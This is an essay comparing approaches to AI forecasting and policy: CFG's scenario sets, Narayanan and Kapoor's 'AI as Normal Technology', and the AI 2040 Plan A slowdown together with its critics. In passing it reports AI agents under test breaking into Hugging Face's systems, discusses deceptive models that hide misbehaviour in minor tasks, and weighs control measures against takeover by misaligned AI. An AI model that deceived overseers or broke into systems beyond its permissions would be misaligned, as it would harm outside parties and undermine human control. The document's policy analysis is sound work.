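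If a single story makes people forget the alternatives, an author can write the alternatives too. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for policymakers in 2025 with *The future of AI*. It presents five scenarios based on whether AI that automates research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and on whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

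In Plateau, developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company stakes its future on one enormous training run. In the first ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap, modest AI tools spread through everyday life. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A competitor publishes a similar model, a research group removes its safeguards, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops and local governments. A reader needs both endings to see how much could depend on one technical result that nobody can predict.

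The two questions are a simplified guide to a more elaborate method. CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent. These included whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether researchers find a reliable way to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree on binding limits on AI. CFG treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations of answers.

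The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts then criticized the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations, but the experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027. Their feedback changed the plots. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and it added an ending in which the rivalry continues without a war. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025.

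This method, called morphological analysis, makes it harder to overlook a possibility by accident, but people still have to decide which combinations to discard. CFG ruled out an arms race between governments unless AI had already greatly accelerated AI research. That rule alone removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. Unless there was an international agreement, CFG also ruled out futures in which one developer was a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Taken literally, those two conditions are compatible if the developer in front is Chinese, and European officials might want to consider that future.

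CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable choice for a planning exercise, but it means the share of endings that go badly is not an estimate of probability, because it partly reflects what the team thought officials should prepare for.

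Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, and CFG notes that they used the same method. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. At one extreme is "AI disappoints", and others include "AI 'wild west'" and "Advanced AI on a knife edge". Civil servants can use both the British and CFG sets to look for policies that would be useful in most of the futures, without first settling when superintelligence will arrive.

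### What a scenario set gains and loses

There is some evidence that using several scenarios improves decisions. Phadnis et al. (2014) ran experiments in which experts judged long-range investments in their own field. Working with multiple scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in a particular scenario and fell if it did badly. Afterwards, they preferred more flexible options, which is sensible when the future is uncertain.

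Most scenario planners refuse to say which future is most likely. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) lists their reasons. They think probabilities suggest more precision than anyone has, distract from the story and make a plausible scenario look like a prediction. They also fear that clients will prepare only for the most likely future, even though an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. Many therefore want clients to treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

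But treating ten endings as equally likely gives each a 10% chance, and there is no particular reason to believe that figure. Some decisions depend on it. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and would prevent €5 billion of damage, but only in one ending. It is worth buying on average if that ending has more than a 20% chance, so a government can't decide without estimating the chance. It is hard to advise anyone about the future without saying something about probability. CFG considered giving likelihoods and chose not to, yet one of its main conclusions is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

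Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers given several scenarios still often anchor on one of them, and may choose it because it fits what they already believe. The scenarios can also share a mistake, in which case even dozens of them may give little protection. By one account that they quote, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

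A set of scenarios is also harder to publicize. AI 2027 was easy to describe because it had a year in its title and one plot until its final branch. A journalist cannot easily summarize ten endings in a headline, and few people other than professional planners will read them all. CFG aimed for about ten storylines partly to avoid overwhelming its readers. This matters less if the intended readers are a few hundred officials, but a set is a poor choice for anyone who wants to get voters talking about AI.

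The greatest drawback of publishing several scenarios instead of one is that the forecasters are harder to score. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026. That was wrong, because AI kept improving quickly that year, but CFG never said that it expected Plateau to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to publish and explain their misses, whereas a group with several scenarios can always point to another that did better, so it and its readers learn less from events. CFG did estimate how fast the largest training runs would grow in each scenario, from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times in Take-off before a gradual slowdown. Others could check those estimates, but this would show only which scenario came closest, not whether CFG had good judgement.

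Tetlock has since argued for combining the two approaches. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes using scenarios to decide what to ask and probabilistic forecasts to answer it. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes how RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned a similar idea into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, identifies the forces behind them and the early signs of each, and turns the most informative signs into questions with a definite answer. Forecasters give probabilities, which the team feeds back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts an important assumption, the team reconsiders the scenario.

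CFG's scenarios would suit this treatment because the team defined its nine factors precisely. Forecasters could estimate the chance that 20 countries or regions, including the three major powers, agree on binding limits on AI by 2030, and revise the estimate every few months. Officials reading the scenarios could then see whether such an agreement had become more or less likely since the team wrote them.

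## AI as Normal Technology: the sceptics' alternative to scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments can prepare for AI without scenario forecasts or probabilities of catastrophe. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. In it, they describe the future they expect and make recommendations, whereas many critics of AI scenarios only point out faults in other people's forecasts.

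"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that it will transform the economy over decades, and that governments should treat it much as they have treated other powerful technologies. The word doesn't mean trivial, since the paper also calls electricity and the internet normal.

### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and reorganized companies. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage.

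"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. Large productivity gains took nearly 40 years, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a sepsis detection tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

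### Capability and power

Many people fear that AI will become more and more capable until it is powerful enough to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. An AI system that invests better than any banker has no power over a bank's money until the bank gives it access. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that very capable AI will become powerful, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting that much power.

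Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind. Modern humans can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI is another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander of the AI 2027 team replied that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools more than on biology. That is fair, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Their comparison also fails in chess, where they concede that a person with a computer can hardly do better than follow its moves.

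People can keep control of an AI system without approving everything it does. Engineers can give it access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want these controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. In the self-driving car industry, Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies faced much less pressure, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

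"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. A deceptive system might deliberately perform well in those minor jobs. The paper treats deception as "a mere engineering problem", since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. That assumes detection will keep up with deception, which nobody has shown.

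### What they recommend

Some policies that would help contain a superintelligence would do harm if AI is a normal technology. Licensing only a few companies to build powerful models would make the companies easier for governments to watch, but it would also give them more power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly choose policies that help in either case. They call their overall approach resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

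| Aim | Examples | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes AI, hire technical experts into government, cooperate internationally | Still useful |
| Prepare for particular harms | Early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
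| Spread AI and control over it | Promote competition and openly released models, have several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

They also want governments to collect much better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. To spread the benefits, they suggest training workers, opening up government data, strengthening safety nets and perhaps taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, including licences to build it and bans on releasing models openly. They argue that such rules are hard to enforce when the know-how is widespread, and that they leave society vulnerable if a model leaks.

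### Why they distrust probabilities and scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash, or calculated from known rules, as a poker player calculates odds. They conclude that published estimates are personal judgements, often orders of magnitude apart. Their 2024 essay on these estimates, included in the essay list *At a glance*, is subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

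"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. It compares this to an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The example is an odd choice for people who distrust probabilities, because a 2% chance was a good reason to keep measuring, though astronomers calculated that number from a precise model of orbits and AI researchers have nothing like it.

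"AI as Normal Technology" also objects on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is compatible with Huw Price's rule that even a small chance of extinction deserves study, since the paper also calls for more research on risks. But it conflicts with using a 5% or 10% estimate of that chance to justify a ban.

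In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They write that the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply, "Pretty much like the world in 2025". The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and considers it a weakness that they have no scenario to offer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already share the team's view of AI, and that human choices could lead to very different futures. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which predicted technology well but, as he conceded to one of them, predicted social effects poorly.

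Narayanan and Kapoor do make forecasts, though. They describe their picture as the median outcome, and "decades, not years" is a claim about timing. But they have declined to attach a probability to it, which makes it harder to score than AI 2027.

### Resilient to what?

Some preparations help against many different threats. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and can run on paper for a week is better protected against criminals, a rogue AI agent and a power cut. Government expertise and a free press are also broadly useful. But offline records don't help against an engineered virus, and most of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are for dangers they have named. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, proposes using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids,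 paying people who find software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

Each of these proposals depends on a threat model. Resilience is therefore hard to plan without some idea of how the harm would happen, though it doesn't require a date or a full story. A scenario can also help find weak points. The Dark Winter smallpox exercise, for instance, exposed the kind of hospital shortage that a resilient country would want to fix.

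Policymakers would also find it hard to do without probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on hospital computers and how much on DNA screening, and any decision implies some view of which threat matters more. The policy in the last row of the table also depends on probabilities. Suppose that releasing powerful models openly brings a benefit of 1 if AI is normal and does 100 times as much harm if superintelligence is near. Open release is then worth doing on average only if the chance that superintelligence is near is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "cautiously" pursuing such policies, so they must think either that the chance is low or that the harm would be limited.

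Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Officials would need to know what signs to look for. The two have begun working on this, and plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

Resilience is of limited use against extinction, because a society can't recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that their defences also make it harder for a shock to become a catastrophe. If AI could not get hold of a virus or break into a power grid, its goals would matter less. This is plausible for AI about as capable as the people defending against it, but much less plausible for superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect.

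### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a workshop with Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) in the magazine Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the two sides together, wrote the first draft.

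Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything while being faster and cheaper. All five authors think that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They expected AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, but would not have been very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely".

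They agree that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current systems control anything critical on their own. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government, and rules that make developers disclose their safety measures. They also agree that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous.

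Large disagreements remain. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI 2027 co-writers think progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would still have to wait for real-world data and experience. The AI 2027 co-writers also consider alignment essential because they expect every other form of control to fail against strong AGI.

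An official who can't tell which side is right could still adopt the policies both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that by May 2026 the US government had taken no concrete action even on these. They think this is because resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly, while restricting AI companies requires only an order from the president.

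### Events since 2025

Narayanan defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference speech. AI had become much more capable, he said, but he saw little sign of mass unemployment. The number of radiologists had grown despite a famous prediction that the job would soon disappear. He and Kapoor had also looked at companies that blamed AI for layoffs of software engineers, and found that every one was under financial pressure. He said writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and AI had not reduced the work of deciding what to build or taking responsibility for it.

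His team had also tested whether AI agents were becoming more reliable. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which is useful, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed than the speech suggests. Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable, but in 2025 he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Total employment can also stay stable while hiring of beginners falls. Even so, the economy has so far changed slowly enough to persuade some people who reject the rest of the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accuses the pair of jumping from gradual effects to the conclusion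 that AI resembles past technologies. Another version of the critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

The sceptics have been less accurate about what AI can do. Everyone behind the joint statement expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In July 2026 Narayanan thought AI was nowhere near the great creative leaps of human scientists, though he allowed for a few exceptions in mathematics. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He and Kapoor can answer that their case never depended on AI being weak, and they wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But that makes their view very hard to test without waiting to see how the economy changes. In *AI is not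 a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the burden of proof has shifted to people who think there are human tasks AI will never learn.

Safety is a bigger problem for the sceptics. "AI as Normal Technology" argued that risks arise when companies deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026, so harm reached outsiders before any ordinary deployment. The harm was limited and people stopped the agents, roughly as defenders of resilience would hope. Still, the incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that a badly behaved system will fail safely in minor jobs first.

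The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he thought the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. In their reply that May, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt AI, and they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They accepted that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, but opposed relying on restrictions for long because openly available models were only months behind.

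Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. He doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work, since a new drug, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. But in 2025 he and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself.

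### Sceptics in the room

Narayanan and Kapoor say that only in Silicon Valley could anyone mistake them for sceptics, but the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio accepts the label. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares going to a conference on artificial general intelligence to attending a religious service of another faith. He found the people there sincere and well-meaning, but noticed that anyone who raised doubts about the technology first apologized for sounding like a sceptic, and that people treated discussing the power of AI companies as bringing in politics.

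Salvaggio thinks such meetings need sceptics because overestimating AI is dangerous. Officials who believe today's systems are a few years from superhuman intelligence may trust them with decisions the systems handle badly. He also called AI "hopelessly stupid", which did not fit its progress over the following year, but a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still make bad decisions about who deserves a welfare payment.

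In his view, warnings about existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists more than realism has, because the warnings match decades of science fiction. He supports this with his own experience but no measurements. Some critics find even Narayanan and Kapoor too accommodating. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal.

### A quieter success

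AI 2027 had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, and the vice president read it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay was announced in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which has since taken the essay's name. The announcement had 286 likes after twelve days and, according to the newsletter's front page, 565 a year after publication. In 2026 a conference biography of Narayanan gave the newsletter's readership as over 75,000. These numbers measure different things, but they suggest that the essay's audience was much smaller than AI 2027's and kept growing.

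The essay did better with people who write about policy. Within about a month in 2025, three New York Times opinion articles discussed it in depth, and The Economist and The New Yorker also covered it. In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show introduced it as "extremely influential" in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. "Normal technology" is also one of the two main perspectives in the Federation of American Scientists' global security report, *Converging Risks*. As with AI 2027, none of this links the essay to a particular law.

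Length probably doesn't explain the difference in attention, because the essay runs to about 15,000 words and AI 2027 is also long. The essay's lack of a story is a better explanation. It is hard to make a popular video about factories slowly rearranging their machines, and in the experiment with the cartoon about a climate march, a story moved people when facts alone did not. Tone matters too. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) opens by observing that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology, and gives Kokotajlo as its example. But AI 2027 is both alarming and a story, and it also had a date in its title and a co-author with a large following, so comparing it with the essay can't show which of these mattered most.

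The essay's short, memorable title helped, but it also misled people. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a law professor thought it could become a catchphrase like "Code is Law". Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. They complained that the new readers had misunderstood them, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving.

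The calm tone appealed to some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor heard from people who led AI strategy at companies in various industries. They had been planning for slow change and had begun to wonder, amid the hype, whether that was a mistake.

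## AI 2040: testing policy recommendations by writing them into a scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies but decline to write a scenario. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, thinks policies need scenarios at least as much as forecasts do. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team challenges anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which governments adopt the policy and it makes the world better. The team calls this scenario scrutiny and regards failure to produce such a story as "a big red flag".

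Successfully writing a recommendation into a scenario proves much less than failing to do so. The team compares the exercise to a construction firm's bid. A blueprint and cost estimates aren't enough reason to hire a firm, but a client can reasonably refuse to consider one that doesn't provide them.

### A pause, and then a liability law

The team tried the method on its own proposal that the United States and China should agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree with that one-sentence proposal.

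A story about the pause has to include a president who offers it, a reason for Beijing to accept, and an account of what happens next, when each government could gain a lead by secretly carrying on. At each step, the team asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A pause without inspections fails this test, so the story needs inspections. While drafting this part, the team realized that much of the technology for checking a pause did not exist, so it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. This also changed what the team wanted governments to do now.

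Another of the team's examples is a law that would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The team imagines this law in force at the turning point of AI 2027, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while its Chinese competitor is two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little here. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it gives up its lead to China.

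The result depends on the choice of story, though. If criminals use a public model to attack hospitals, the courts still function afterwards, and the prospect of damages gives the developer a good reason to prevent the attack. The team accepts this and agrees that liability could be a useful part of a larger package. It says that people can then argue about which future is more plausible. That is better than arguing about whether liability sounds sensible, but two people with different threat models can put the same law through the same test and get opposite results.

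### Who gave the order?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog post raised a different problem, that scenarios "instantiate authority". Somebody in the story has to order the pause, and once the president has done so and the companies have obeyed, readers can easily forget that the president may have no such power. The story contains unstated assumptions about who can overrule whom and who complies without being forced. If nobody could legitimately pause, verify or enforce anything, the commenter concluded, the story is "fiction with incentives elided".

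The equilibrium test deals with part of this, since a company that would lose billions by obeying has a reason to refuse. But someone can have a motive to act without having the legal power. A president could sincerely want to halt every training run and still lose in court. Authors could reduce the problem by naming the law, agency and budget behind each order in the story, which would make it duller but much more useful to officials.

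### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

AI Futures Project published its own attempt, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who led the project. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

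In the plot summarized in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the turning point comes in 2029. After a 2028 presidential election dominated by AI, the US president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts because it is behind and worries about what America might do to it with superintelligence. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare their sales and purchases, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops, although people can still use existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Most of the world then joins the agreement.

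Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- They publish almost all their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties in a model.
- Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress comes from larger data centres more than from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a building but can't make people forget an idea.

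The last principle leads to the plan's proposal for "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines to stop its rival from taking them. A government that broke the agreement would therefore lose most of what it hoped to gain.

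In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable while researchers work on alignment. Regulators wait until 2040 to let careful development toward superintelligence begin.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the plan doesn't wait fifty years. He argues that treaties decay, noting that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last big arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train one, and inspectors could then no longer find every offender.

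### The other branches and their odds

The authors also sketch what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if America attempted it from early that year, and five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. These are the figures that Hamamoto gives:

| Plan | Avoids a takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Chance that it happens |
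|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies by law | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but expect a halt to break down within a decade or so and the race to resume with less safety research done.

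The columns are easy to confuse. Hamamoto's first version presented 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, which he later corrected. The 42% applies only if America tries the plan, and none of the authors thinks that is likely.

Recommending a plan with a 3% to 15% chance of happening can still make sense. By Lifland's estimates, Plan A is 47 percentage points more likely than Plan D to avoid a takeover. A campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from D to A would therefore raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by about half a point, which is a lot if the alternative is losing control of the world. The benefit depends on whose estimates one uses. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. Since no author gives Plan A more than 81%, the gain by Greenblatt's estimate is at most 26 points. Lifland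 is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, but he is confident that A is substantially better than B, C or D.

### What would count as being wrong

AI 2027 was meant to be accurate, so its authors could check it against events, and AI progress turned out somewhat slower than they had predicted. The AI Futures Project calls the sequel, AI 2040, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander says the authors assume that America makes only good decisions, but every other country has to behave believably and will cheat if it would benefit. The authors recommend adopting the plan and predict what would follow.

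Nobody can score those predictions unless somebody adopts the plan. If the next president ignores it, we will never learn whether China would have signed. Readers have also had trouble telling the hopes from the predictions. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained of "selective optimism", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The team says it wishes it had separated the two better, and published a list of the plan's assumptions to help.

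### Would either government sign?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is the most thorough criticism of the plan's politics. He argues that two countries can fear the same disaster and still have no bargain that both would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse to give. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they don't give it a reason to keep them once its leaders or its relative power have changed. The scenario requires the agreement to last eleven years, but Friedman notes that the team itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that it will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten.

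Friedman also makes the best version of the complaint that the scenario invents political authority. American data centres are private property, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve treaties, yet in the story the president rapidly reorganizes the whole industry. China becomes open to outside auditors, so each country acquires the other's strengths. He concludes that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". This objection is hard to answer. The authors can reply that they only stipulated America's good sense and worked hard on everyone else's incentives, but even a sensible president would need sixty-seven votes in the Senate to get a treaty approved.

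A LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the agreement has a gap in how it settles disputes. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and objects that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way.

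The critic adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. No comparable instrument detects dangerous AI, and experts disagree about it, so a government could never be sure why its rival was about to use the switch. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even muddling through with full transparency would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a cautious official would still want to know the procedure before giving a rival power over the national economy.

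### Who would hold the power

Other critics think the plan would be bad even if it worked. Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist at an AI company, fears it would create an apparatus for controlling research and computing that a future government could use for repression. He points out that states have caused more of history's horrors than commerce has. He also thinks societies should proceed mostly by trial and error, and he doubts the plan's economics, in which American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone.

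*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI 2040 team, quotes his criticisms at length and answers them one by one. The team says that its plan spreads power among more companies and countries, and that ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race would. The plan doesn't propose nationalizing any company. The team argues that the American government can already commandeer companies under emergency laws or block their exports, and that Plan A would at least let the public see what officials were doing. The reply was bad-tempered, and the team later softened it and withdrew two of its claims, according to Hamamoto.

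The LessWrong critic raises a more specific worry about surveillance. Inspectors could read what passes through the data centres, and in the story nearly all business and politics passes through them. Under the plan, some private use would go unrecorded, but full protection is limited to the equivalent of 100,000 high-end chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion are allowed without it, a ratio of one to a million. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and asked whether surveillance would be any milder under the other plans. Another commenter answered that governments able to carry out Plan A could as easily carry it out without the privacy rules, and would have every reason to prefer that.

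That last objection seems right to me only insofar as it applies to any strong government with advanced AI, which was also its author's point. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that the rules would mainly cover specialized AI chips rather than phones and laptops, and would make chip-making one of the more annoying industries to work in without much affecting anyone's freedom. This answers concerns about personal devices, but not concerns about the privacy of what people type into AI systems.

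### Proposals without a story

The team has also made recommendations without writing a scenario around them. According to Hamamoto, it published tentative options for regulating American companies in August 2026 and admitted that none was as polished as AI 2040. One option would let companies automate AI research only with less capable models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for certain uses, say 70% for serving outside users and 25% for safety research done in the open, leaving 5% for everything else.

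On 30 September Kokotajlo gave a simpler version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee. He cited estimates that the leading laboratories use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and said that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race. It would also free computing power for useful products and safety research.

Lifland's estimates for AI 2040 give a rough idea of how much time domestic rules might add. He expects the period between the first automated coder and an AI capable of taking over to last about a year in a race, a year and a half if America regulates its own companies, and six years under Plan A. Someone told only that regulation would slow the race might have guessed a delay much longer than six months, so even a very uncertain model adds useful detail to the recommendation.

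A 10% limit is far easier to explain to a senator than data centres in Mongolia, and it needs no treaty. But a scenario about it would soon involve a company close to its limit, with billions of dollars depending on its next model. Its managers would be tempted to relabel some experiments as product development or safety work, and an inspector would have to tell the difference. The rule also wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The team replied in August that slowing American companies slows China too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms.

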